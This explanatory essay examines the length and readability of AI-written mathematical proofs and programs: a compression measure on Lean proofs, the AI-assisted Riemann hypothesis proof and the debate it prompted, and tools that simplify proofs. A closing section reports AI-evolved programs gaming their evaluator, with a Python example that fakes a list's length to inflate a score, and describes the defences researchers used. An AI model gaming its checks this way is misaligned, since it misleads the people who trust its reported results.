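Aryal wanted to compare proofs of different theorems without relying on one group's style of writing. The solution was to compare each proof with a version of itself that has no intermediate claims. Logicians call such a claim a cut, and a proof without any is cut-free. To remove a cut, one replaces every use of the claim with the claim's own proof. The cut-free version of the small example is

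```
Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h k)
```

which is slightly shorter than the original, because the proof used its claim only once.

Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every cut can be removed from a proof in standard systems of logic. But the resulting proof can be enormous, because a claim that the original uses ten times must be proved ten times. The philosopher George Boolos described an inference that can be proved in a few pages, but whose cut-free proofs would not fit in the physical universe. Some proofs in the Lean library mathlib would grow by a factor of at least 2^300. Aryal's program calculates the exact sizes of the expanded proofs without writing them out, by storing each repeated part once and counting its copies.

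Counting steps shows how much claims shorten a proof. Suppose a cut-free proof has 100 steps, made up of the same 20-step argument four times and 20 other steps. Stating the argument once as a claim and referring to it four times reduces the proof to 45 steps: 20 for the argument, 20 for the rest, four for the references and one for introducing the claim. If the author uses the claim in only two of the four places and writes the argument out in the other two, the proof has 83 steps.

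Realized compression is the share of the possible saving that the author achieves, measured on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(*S*/*A*) / log₂(*S*/*G*)

Here *S* is the size of the cut-free proof, *A* is its size with only the author's space-saving claims, and *G* is its size when an automatic procedure names every repeated part worth naming. In the example, the author who used the claim twice gets log₂(100/83)/log₂(100/45), or about 23%. For a whole library, Aryal sums the numerators and denominators separately over all the proofs before dividing. The automatic procedure may miss a better arrangement, so the true share could be lower.

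### What the comparison found

OpenAI has released a library of 524 projects of AI-written mathematics. Aryal chose 96 at random, about as many as a personal laptop could handle, and compiled them all with the same version of mathlib. Aryal also used three smaller collections from other AI systems, covering sphere packing, the 2025 Putnam competition and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathlib was the main human reference. Because its contributors review and polish every proof, Aryal added a second reference of 11 projects from two human research efforts.

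The table covers proofs with at least ten steps:

| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 | 353 | 29 |
| Larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% | 55% |
| Realized compression | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% | 30% | 33% |
| Realized compression, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% | not given | not given |

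OpenAI's proofs therefore state claims that save no work and repeat arguments that a claim could have replaced. This repetition fits Letovsky's suspicion that AI-written proofs repeat patterns instead of naming them.

Automation explains part of the gap in realized compression. OpenAI's proofs call automated tactics in 21% of cases, against 4% for mathlib's. The certificates these tactics produce contain many repeated parts that no author can name. When Aryal kept only proofs without automation, the gap narrowed from 31% against 73% to 55% against 86%. Automation does not explain the 40% figure for useless claims, since OpenAI's excess of such claims is just as clear in proofs without it.

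The comparison with human research code is fairer than the one with mathlib, because both kinds of project aim at particular results and nobody has polished them for general use. OpenAI still does worse in proofs without automation, with 55% against 82%. But the human projects come from only two efforts, so the 82% could change a lot with more data.

The percentages also make the difference sound larger than it is, because most proofs have little to compress. When Aryal's averages are converted back from logarithms, an OpenAI proof is typically about 11% longer than the best arrangement the program found, and a mathlib proof about 2% longer. Naming repeated parts could have halved the length of only 1.1% of the OpenAI proofs.

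A claim that saves no space may still help a reader. In a long argument, stating "*x* ≤ *z*" separately can be useful even if only the next line uses it. In mathlib itself, 74% of claims are of this kind. So the 40% figure is good evidence that OpenAI's proofs are laid out differently, but weak evidence that people find them harder to read.

Aryal's measure also misses the kind of repetition that matters most in mathematics, because it counts two parts as the same only if they are identical. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form, with a variable, and apply it to different cases. The measure does not penalize a proof that treats the cases 3, 5 and 7 separately when one argument would cover every odd number.

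### Controls, and first impressions that failed

Longer proofs may simply be harder to arrange well, so Aryal compared proofs whose cut-free forms were similar in size. Mathlib's proofs still achieved more of the possible compression in every group above 30 steps.

Aryal also compared the kinds of steps in each proof, ignoring names and details and keeping only each step's general form. For example, combining *a* = *b* with *b* = *c* to get *a* = *c* counts as the same kind of step whatever the letters mean. OpenAI's mix of steps was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of the library. The ratio fell to between 3.4 and 3.9 when Aryal counted each certificate as a single step and, in some versions of the test, left out routine rewriting. The comparison does not control for subject matter, so some of the remaining difference may come from the topics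 rather than the author.

Several early findings changed under closer inspection:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's, but mostly because they call more automation. The human research projects are about as long.
- OpenAI's proofs seemed to contain slightly more repetition that their own claims could save. Without automation, the difference was no longer statistically significant.
- OpenAI's proofs leave more assumptions unused than mathlib's do, but so do the human research projects. This may just be typical of unfinished work.
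- With 67 projects, OpenAI's separate lemmas seemed to save more space than mathlib's. With 94 projects, the difference was no longer significant.
- A statistical model trained on mathlib found the steps in both libraries equally predictable. When Aryal excluded proofs with wasteful claims, OpenAI's steps became harder to predict than mathlib's. The unnecessary claims were so routine that they had hidden the difference.

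Aryal also tested the measuring program against a theorem that limits how much certain proofs can grow when their claims are removed. At first, more than half of the relevant mathlib proofs seemed to exceed that limit, which is impossible, so the program had to be wrong. Aryal found and fixed the errors. The AI coding agent Claude Code had written all the code, so a check that did not depend on the code was especially valuable.

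Aryal could not remove a bias toward shorter proofs from the data. Some collections used older versions of Lean, and many of their proofs, especially the longer ones, no longer compile. The Olympiad collection lost 67% of its theorems and the sphere packing collection lost 20%. Tactics also create waste in human-written libraries. Mathlib's proof that a certain 8 × 8 matrix has determinant 1 has 561,653 steps in its cut-free form, and naming the repeated parts would reduce it to 21,052.

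### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the primes deviate from their average distribution. It states that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to *x* is never much more than about √*x* away from a standard estimate.

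On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis after months of work with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

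Other people confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. The formal statement is the one already in mathlib, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

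The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked the proof and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compile and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

However, the code was almost useless as an explanation. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report from the Chinese technology press, says that only one of the files contained comments. Volunteers began to map the proof and found that the final argument needs just 6.6% of the code, which is still more than a million lines. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that mathlib lacked. Much of the code is therefore known mathematics in formal form, and a specialist could replace large parts of it with textbook references.

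Volunteers also tried to shorten the proof automatically by deleting code that the final theorems do not use. This removed at most 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. The proof was long because of its approach, so making it much shorter required a rewrite.

The rewrite came quickly, on November 25, when Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. This version also passed Rubinstein's checks. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. At the original's ratio of pages to lines, 76,000 lines would fill roughly 1,300 pages.

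Sernau's group also released an edition for readers, with explanations and a guide to the files. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. The group was trying to shorten the proof by a factor of 200, but evidently found that the shortest version was not the best one to read.

### What readers have learned from it

Readers now have a good outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into 14 components and three main stages:

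1. **A limit on sums over primes.** The proof constructs certain weighted sums over the primes and shows that they stay below about *x*^(1/2), give or take a tiny change in the exponent. The limit holds throughout stretches of numbers from *Y* to *Y*^1.5, for values of *Y* as large as one likes.
2. **No zeros to the right of the line.** A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make these sums grow faster than the limit allows, so no such zero exists.
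3. **No zeros to the left.** The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

The difficulty is almost entirely in the first stage. The last two stages use well-understood methods, and people have checked them separately by assuming the limit. To prove the limit, the argument uses chains of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. A chain has about √*x* lifts, or about a thousand when *x* is a million. The argument also uses deep results about the symmetries of equations.

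The written explanations are incomplete at the same point. With help from several AI systems, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later. The guide is meant to explain the proof in the style of traditional number theory, but it reduces the key limit to thirteen separate assumptions and does not fully prove any of them.

Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a much shorter derivation that builds on Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide. The derivation needs only an average of a weighted sum over certain primes, taken at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz says in the summary that the paper does not derive the main arithmetic limit.

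Readers can explain why a limit on prime sums would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they cannot yet fully explain why the limit holds. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The explanations are less than two weeks old, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

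It is also unclear how new the central ideas are. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the fields of mathematics that the proof uses and compares the approach to brute force in computer chess. Zador writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. But Zador is not a mathematician and generated the map automatically from the text and code. Such a map shows which fields a proof uses but could easily miss a new way of combining them.

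Other recent results also show that the form of a proof matters. On the day of the announcement, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A proof about the Euler equations for fluids came first because it has a readable paper. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations came second because its strategy is clear but its paper needs rewriting. The Riemann proof came last, although Tao noted that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge about it.

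A readable paper may not match the formal proof it accompanies. OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with both a paper and Lean code. Aryal cites an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that parts of the paper and the code do not correspond. In one step, the paper needs four extra derivatives where the Lean version uses five. The formal proof certifies only what is in the code, so readers of the paper may learn an argument that nobody has checked.

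The opposite case, a proposed proof that people could read but not rely on, also arose on November 20. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis without AI. According to Torres, several people used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours.

### Whether an unexplained proof is a proof

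Many people in this dispute cite the geometer William Thurston, who asked in a 1994 essay how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. His best-known example was the four-color theorem, the theorem that four colors are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people already knew the theorem was true and wanted to understand why. In his view, it had little to do with doubts about the proof.

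Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, applies this view to AI and proposes that mathematicians define their job as producing human understanding. Thurston expected formalization to help simplify and clarify mathematics, but he insisted that proofs people can understand and check are the most important kind.

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) go further, arguing that a genuine proof must be both logical, so that a machine can check it, and intelligible, so that people can grasp, share and use its ideas. In the past, the two went together because nobody could write a long and complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI systems can now produce the logical part alone. On this view, OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes gave mathematicians an answer, but the problem is not solved until they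 also have an intelligible proof.

They accept that intelligibility is not enough either. One of their examples is Thurston's own work on three-dimensional spaces. It contained a major insight, but critics complained in 1993 that its incomplete proofs held up other researchers.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, apply the argument to Alpöge's result. They add that a traditional proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they can in principle check the proof themselves. This proof has 17 million lines, so a person can rerun the checking software but cannot follow the reasoning. That is a real loss, but a smaller one than it may seem, because mathematicians already trust results from fields they do not know, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, and several independent programs are more reliable than most human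 referees.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "proof." If the definition requires insight, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody has a good reason to doubt it. The same Lean file would also become part of a proof once someone explained it. It is simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis and that people do not yet understand the proof. This wording is compatible with De Toffoli and Duede's main point that mathematicians need more than certainty.

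In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a former research mathematician, describes a theorem that was easy to prove once he had done the hard part, finding the right definitions. He later used one of these definitions to solve a well-known problem, and other mathematicians built on them in a 700-page book. He contrasts "official math," the formal derivation of theorems from axioms, with "secret math," the intuition that people use to create and understand it.

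If Bessis is right, an AI-written proof is most valuable when it contains concepts that people can use elsewhere. Neither a successful check in Lean nor Aryal's measurements can show whether a proof contains such concepts. Holtz's derivation is an early sign that people can reuse parts of the Riemann proof, but so far they have reused those parts only to prove the same theorem.

### Who gets credit for explaining a proof

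In *Disgusted by AI?*, the Düsseldorf mathematician Marcus Zibrowius (2026) doubts that mathematicians ever valued understanding as much as they now claim. He argues that they have always rewarded whoever reached a result first. A new proof could lead to a job, while a clear explanation of an old one earned a compliment. Few people apply for grants to make a known proof easier to understand. Zibrowius also recalls an eminent colleague who gave up a summer holiday to publish a construction from an AI model, fearing that someone else would ask the model the same question.

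Zibrowius's evidence is mostly anecdotal, but his point about jobs and grants is hard to deny. It does not contradict De Toffoli and Duede, because they describe what mathematics should aim for, while he describes what it has funded. He concludes that those priorities may have been wrong, and argues that AI companies have only taken the existing culture to its extreme.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to proposals to keep AI away from certain problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that the goal is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discovery. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who refuse a quick cure from AI because they value the experience of running experiments. He compares opponents of AI to a coachman who sees the first cars and insists that the real purpose of travel is to enjoy the scenery.

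The cancer comparison fits results that people can use without understanding them, since patients benefit from a drug even if nobody knows how it works. Many theorems are not like that. Mathematicians had already explored many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true, so they hoped a proof would also bring new methods. Juhász's own argument depends on proofs doing this, because he says that an AI-written proof gives people new techniques to study when it is checkable and human-readable. The 17 million lines were checkable but not human-readable, and the later guides are attempts to make the proof readable.

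Juhász wants people to understand the results, as do De Toffoli and Duede, so their positions are closer than their examples suggest. The two sides differ mainly on whether a proof that nobody understands already counts as an achievement, and on whether it will help or hinder later understanding.

On the second question, Terence Tao (2026) warned in a Mastodon post shortly before OpenAI's announcement that a mainly AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well without a solution, so finding one would have little direct practical use. The problem is valuable largely for the methods that people develop while working on it. Juhász's answer to this kind of worry is that solved problems usually lead to deeper questions.

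The Riemann proof gives some support to Juhász. Within two weeks, people had mapped it, rewritten it and published partial explanations. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that a talk about it in Cambridge nearly overfilled the lecture theatre. But the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and most results will get much less attention.

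Bessis gives an example of what can happen to the others. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but now thinks his claim removed the incentive. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao proposes giving more credit for digesting proofs, including finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof." There is plenty of this work to do, since OpenAI's release in October 2026 contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

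## Ways to get simpler programs and to extract the idea behind them

People who want to understand a machine's result often begin by simplifying it. Some searches favor short programs, and other tools simplify a program or proof after the machine produces it. Both approaches can reduce clutter, but people still have to find the idea in what remains.

### Penalizing length during the search

Automatically generated programs tended to grow too long well before language models began writing them. In genetic programming, a computer makes random changes to programs, recombines their parts and keeps those that score best. The programs often keep growing long after their scores have nearly stopped improving, which researchers call bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) notes that bloated programs can be slow to run, hard to interpret and difficult to improve further.

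*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reviews two explanations for why evolved programs accumulate useless code. First, more long programs than short ones produce any given behavior. For example, *x* + 1 has the same output as *x* + 1 + 0 and *x* + 1 + 0 + 0, so a search that scores programs only by their output will find long versions more often. Second, useless code protects a program from harmful changes. If only 10 of a program's 100 parts affect its behavior, a random change to one part has no effect nine times out of ten, and the program's descendants usually keep its score.

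Language models do not edit at random, so this protection may matter less in a system like AlphaEvolve, but they tend to write too much code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes a benchmark called SlopCodeBench, in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most cases the code became wordier and worse structured. Instructions about quality improved the first version but did not slow the decline, so asking for simple code is probably not enough in a search that edits its programs hundreds of times. The review also warns that language models used as judges have a length-related bias, which could affect AlphaEvolve's optional simplicity grade, since a language model assigns it.

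A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for size. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) gives a formula suggested by John Koza, a pioneer of the field:

selection score = original score − *c* × size

The constant *c* sets the price of each extra line. Here are three invented programs with three different values of *c*:

| Program | Original score | Lines | *c* = 0.00001 | *c* = 0.0001 | *c* = 0.001 |
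|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.950 | 20 | 0.9498 | 0.948 | **0.930** |
| B | 0.960 | 40 | 0.9596 | **0.956** | 0.920 |
| C | 0.962 | 200 | **0.9600** | 0.942 | 0.762 |

The winning program depends on *c*, and the problem doesn't determine which value is right. A fixed *c* also gives only partial control over the average size of the programs, so some methods adjust *c* during the run.

One can avoid choosing *c* by using length only to break ties, much as FunSearch does. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) shows that, on two simple problems, a search with this rule removes redundant parts and remains efficient. But the rule has little effect on problems like circle packing, where two programs rarely have exactly the same score. For example, C would still rank above B because it scores 0.002 higher, although it is five times as long.

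A preference for short programs can also hinder a search. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) describes one such case. If an improvement needs three new lines and none of them helps alone, a search that adds one line at a time will keep deleting the first before the others are added. A language model can add all three at once, so this is probably less of a problem in modern systems.

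### Keeping the trade-off open

A multi-objective search treats score and simplicity as separate goals and returns several programs instead of one. It discards a program only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on one. In the example, it would keep A, B and C, because each longer program scores higher. It would discard a program with 60 lines and a score of 0.955, since B is shorter and scores higher. The user can see that going from B to C adds 160 lines and raises the score by 0.002.

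*Multi-objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model* (2024) applies this method to heuristics written by a language model. It also considers how much the programs differ, to keep the search varied. According to the paper, earlier work often neglected complexity and readability, although both can be vital in practice.

How much performance a simpler solution gives up depends on the problem. For the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, AlphaEvolve's simple pattern scored about half a percent less than its best irregular one. The layout of 5 and 11 points on two circles was 4% worse. In bin packing, the simple two-threshold rule from Herrmann and Pallez slightly outperformed the evolved rules. None of these results came from a search that penalized length, so they don't show how much such a penalty would reduce performance.

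A length penalty also has the weaknesses of length as a measure. It would favor one call to SLSQP over a page of geometry, and c14 over c12. People running a search can also encourage general ideas without penalizing length, as Georgiev and colleagues did by showing AlphaEvolve only small examples.

### Removing what does nothing

Cleaning up a program is easier than finding a simpler one, because the cleaned version only has to behave the same way as the original. DiSciPLE, a system by Mall and colleagues, cleans up programs during its search. It evolves programs that calculate several features of a satellite image, such as the area covered by buildings, and combines the features in a weighted sum. Repeated editing and recombination left the programs full of redundant code.

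The simplifier represents each program as a network of calculations and deletes every calculation that does not contribute to the output. It then drops any feature whose weight is less than about 5% of the largest weight, along with any code used only for that feature. Each new program goes through this process before it can become a parent.

The 5% rule makes sense only if the features have similar scales. The number for a distance is a thousand times larger in meters than in kilometers, so its weight must be a thousand times smaller to have the same effect. On population density, DiSciPLE's error was 35% lower than that of the closest non-interpretable method. The programs were therefore both simple and accurate, but a comparison with another kind of model does not isolate the effect of the simplifier.

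Deleting unused code would not have cleaned up c12, because its five unnecessary tests run and assign scores. A tool would need the range of item sizes to detect that these scores never affect a decision.

The same kind of cleaning works on Lean proofs. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) presents a tool that makes small changes by fixed rules and has Lean check each one. About half of the accepted changes delete unused facts or steps that never run. Nearly all the others replace a step with a shorter tactic. One pass removed 19.7% of the text from proofs that the AI system Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote for miniF2F, a collection of competition problems. Repeating the process until nothing changed raised this to 27.5%.

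One pass removed only 0.27% from a sample of mathlib's polished proofs. It also removed little from some AI-written proofs: 1.3% from AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition and less than 1% from Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The amount of clutter therefore depends a great deal on which system wrote the proof.

### Naming repeated parts

Once the useless code is gone, a tool can look for code that appears more than once. Library learning collects these shared parts from many programs and turns them into named functions that later programs can use. DreamCoder, an influential early system, alternated between solving a set of tasks and searching its solutions for shared parts to add to its library. Stitch made this search much faster. Another successor, LILO, also had a language model document the new functions, because a function with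 a name like `f17` can shorten programs without making them easier to understand.

Repeated parts may be similar but not identical. The expressions 3*x* + 1 and 5*x* + 1 have the same form, so a tool can replace both with a function that computes *ax* + 1 and takes *a* as an input. LeanPolish does this for facts within a proof. This makes it more flexible than a measure like realized compression, which counts only identical parts as repeats. But these generalizations made up 0.8% of its accepted changes, and Bourigault found no overall saving from them.

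A useful general statement may not come from repetition. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, look for steps in a proof that would make good theorems in their own right. Their system picks out fragments of the proof, designs more general statements based on them, proves those statements, and rewrites the original proof to use them.

They illustrate this with a Putnam problem about compact sets, which behave in some ways like finite sets. The problem is to prove that, for any sequence *K*₀, *K*₁, *K*₂, … of compact sets of fractions, some compact set of fractions lies inside none of them. The idea is to choose a fraction *q*ₙ outside each *K*ₙ and less than 1/(*n* + 1) away from 0. These fractions approach 0, so together with 0 they form a compact set. That set is not inside any *K*ₙ, because it contains *q*ₙ.

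The original AI-written proof had 86 lines and buried this idea in a long argument that the new set is compact. A standard AI assistant moved the argument into a separate lemma that applied only to fractions, only near 0 and only at distances of 1/(*n* + 1), which left 84 lines. Proof-Refactor found two more general facts instead:

- Every nonempty open set of fractions contains a point outside any given compact set.
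- If the *n*th term of a sequence is always within 1/(*n* + 1) of a point, the sequence converges to that point.

With the second fact, the proof could use the mathlib theorem that a convergent sequence and its limit form a compact set. The resulting proof had 52 lines, and its main steps followed the idea closely. Other proofs can also use the two facts, but probably not the assistant's lemma.

### Making Lean proofs shorter

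Aryal notes that more than a third of the proofs from the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than mathlib's own. Later systems learned by trial and error, with a reward for any proof Lean accepted, whatever its length. One such system, Seed-Prover, wrote a 4,357-line proof for a single Olympiad problem, about 16 times the length of the same proof in ordinary mathematical language.

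In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to undo this growth. They started with 145,000 AI-written proofs. For each one, the model proposed four shorter versions, and Lean checked them. The researchers then trained the model on the valid versions that were at least 20% shorter, and repeated the process. To shorten a new proof, the model writes many versions, keeps the shortest valid one and tries to shorten that. After eight rounds of this, the average miniF2F proof fell from 334 tokens (words and symbols) to 75. Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs shrank by about half, although the longest still had 20,506 tokens.

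Entrants in the Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition, had to shorten proofs, reduce the work Lean does to check them, and make sure they compiled on several versions of Lean. *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which an AI agent proposes changes and sees their exact effect on the score. The entry reduced 60 proofs from a total of 85,453 tokens to 11,356, at an average cost of $2.83 per proof.

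The researchers also tried a program that makes only mechanical changes. On 15 practice proofs, it scored 44 out of 100 and the agent scored 92. An unchanged proof scores 33. Large savings came from finding a different proof, which the mechanical program could not do.

In the most extreme case, the proof shrank from 1,754 tokens to 27. The problem starts with a collection of subsets of a finite set with *n* elements. Any two subsets in the collection share an element, and adding any other subset would break this rule. The task is to prove that the collection contains exactly half of all the subsets, or 2^(*n* − 1). The agent identified the problem as an application of a theorem already in mathlib. The new proof cites the theorem, adjusts the arithmetic and uses `grind`, a general automated tactic, for the rest.

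A person can explain the result by pairing each subset with its complement, the set of elements it leaves out. The two share no elements, so at most one of them can be in the collection. If a subset is not in the collection, some member of the collection must share no element with it. That member lies inside the complement. Every subset in the collection shares an element with that member, and therefore with the complement, so the complement must be in the collection. The collection therefore contains exactly one subset from each pair.

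The 27-token proof contains none of this. A reader who knows the mathlib theorem will find the proof very clear, because it shows that the problem is a familiar one, but anyone else has to look up the theorem to learn why the answer is half.

The reductions from different tools vary enormously:

| Tool | Proofs | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| LeanPolish, repeated | miniF2F | 27.5% |
| LeanPolish, repeated | PutnamBench, 19 proofs | 16.1% |
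| ProofOptimizer | miniF2F, 194 proofs | 87.9% |
| ProofOptimizer | PutnamBench, 75 proofs | 57.2% |
| Proof-Refactor | PutnamBench, 96 proofs | 6.5% |
| Arena agent | PutnamBench, 10 proofs | 96.4% |
| Arena agent | Six sources, 60 proofs | 80.2% |

PutnamBench is a collection of Putnam competition problems. The tools in the table started from different proofs and measured length in different ways, so the table doesn't rank them. Proof-Refactor also wasn't designed to make proofs as short as possible.

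### Whether shorter proofs are clearer

Shortening a proof sometimes makes it easier to understand. In one of ProofOptimizer's examples, the original proof of an inequality about triangles gave an automated tactic 18 facts to work with, such as the fact that (*a* − *b*)² is never negative. The shortened proof gives it six, which shows the reader that six are enough. It also takes 1.2 seconds to check instead of 5.6.

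Other proofs become shorter by leaving out the reasoning. In a problem from an American competition, each term of a sequence is 1 more than the one before, and the first 98 terms add up to 137. The task is to show that the terms in even positions add up to 93. The original AI-written proof derives a formula for the *n*th term, works out the first term and calculates the sum. The short version drops the formula, writes out all the terms and passes the resulting equations to an automated tactic. It takes 10.8 seconds to check instead of 0.9.

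The neatest argument, which neither proof uses, pairs each even-position term with the term before it. The even-position term is 1 more in each of the 49 pairs, so the even-position terms add up to 49 more than the others. The two sums total 137, so the larger one is (137 + 49)/2 = 93.

An even slower example is the theorem that two numbers with a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112 add up to at least 72. The original proof assumes a smaller total, which limits both numbers to 71 or less, and quickly rules out 69 of the 71 possible values for the first number. The shorter proof skips this elimination and tries every pair, which increases the checking time from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

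A person can avoid the search by writing the numbers as 8*a* and 8*b*, where *a* and *b* have no common factor. The product of *a* and *b* is 14, so they are either 1 and 14 or 2 and 7, which give totals of 120 and 72.

*Lean Refactor* (2026) describes the same tension between short proofs and proofs that are quick to check. Gu and colleagues partly avoided it by minimizing the work Lean does to check a proof instead of the proof's length. This got rid of the short but slow proofs on miniF2F, and the average length still fell from 334 tokens to 96. Minimizing checking work doesn't guarantee a clearer proof either, but it makes a tool less likely to replace an argument with brute force.

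Some advice for shortening proofs also makes them harder to follow. In *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026), the model's early instructions were to remove any intermediate claim used only once and move its proof to where it was needed. This uses fewer tokens, but readers can rely on such a claim to see what the argument has established so far.

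The studies behind these tools offer little evidence about human readers. Bourigault explicitly does not claim that LeanPolish makes proofs more readable. Fu and colleagues come closest to testing readability, but they used a language model to grade proofs for structure, readability and other qualities. On 12 Putnam proofs from 2025, Proof-Refactor shortened the files less than the standard assistant did (4.5% against 8.3%) but received a higher readability grade (4.26 against 3.99).

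These grades need some caution, partly because the grading rules reward general, reusable lemmas, which the system was built to produce. People reviewed 28 of the problems and agreed with the model about which version was better 75% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. In a further test on some of the problems, Proof-Refactor won 39.1% of its comparisons and lost 52.2%, so its higher average came from winning by large margins rather than winning often. The study did not test whether readers could explain the proofs or use their ideas elsewhere.

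### How mathematicians work with long programs

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve often learn from its results without reading much of the code. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to the AlphaEvolve team and analyzed records of their work.

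An experiment could produce tens of thousands of programs, often over 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians began with the graph of the best score over time. A large jump might indicate a new strategy, while very small steps might come from luck or rounding. The mathematicians also relied heavily on the constructions themselves and on pictures of them. An AI assistant that helped set up each experiment could write the code for the pictures.

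AlphaEvolve's interface also offered short AI-written summaries of the programs, which gave only a vague idea of each strategy but helped users decide which programs were worth opening. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents another recent interface, which explains and compares individual programs and lets users steer the search by suggesting, merging or banning.

Some of the mathematicians let a run continue after it had found a good solution, to see "whether simpler ones might emerge." They wanted to know whether a program used a real strategy or just a lucky arrangement. If it used a strategy, they hoped to apply the idea to other problems. Continuing the run may not work when the score doesn't account for simplicity, since programs tend to get longer during a search. But it can produce several good solutions, and a feature they all share is a natural place to look for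 the idea.

The study led to several mathematical papers, including one on the hypercubes that Williamson and his collaborators found. This suggests that experts can get real mathematics out of long programs. However, the researchers work for Google DeepMind, designed the interface themselves, and had no comparison group. Few other mathematicians could experiment as freely as the participants, who had no strict limits on computing time. The researchers reported what the participants said and did, but not how well they understood the programs.

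A picture can show a symmetry in the construction, but not how the program found it or whether the same method would work for a larger problem.

### Programs that cheat the evaluator

The mathematicians also had to check that high scores were genuine. One participant reported a program that created its own kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. A short invented example shows how this can work in Python:

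```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

If an evaluator uses `len` to count the points in a construction, a `Points` list containing three points will score a million. Although AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, its program can return an object with a false length. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would prevent this, but the person writing the evaluator has to think of it first.

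Bäuerle and colleagues describe several defenses against cheating, though they do not explain how the participant discovered this particular cheat. Before a run, an AI critic checked the evaluator against a list of known loopholes, and users tried the setup on a small scale and looked at the scores and pictures. During the run, users watched for suspicious progress. Some added a second score to count broken rules. When they found a cheat, they usually corrected the evaluator and started again.

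Cheating by programs remained common despite these precautions, and participants often discovered a gap in their specification only when a program exploited it. A short exploratory run is therefore useful even if its results are worthless, because it can expose a loophole before the user starts a run of several days.

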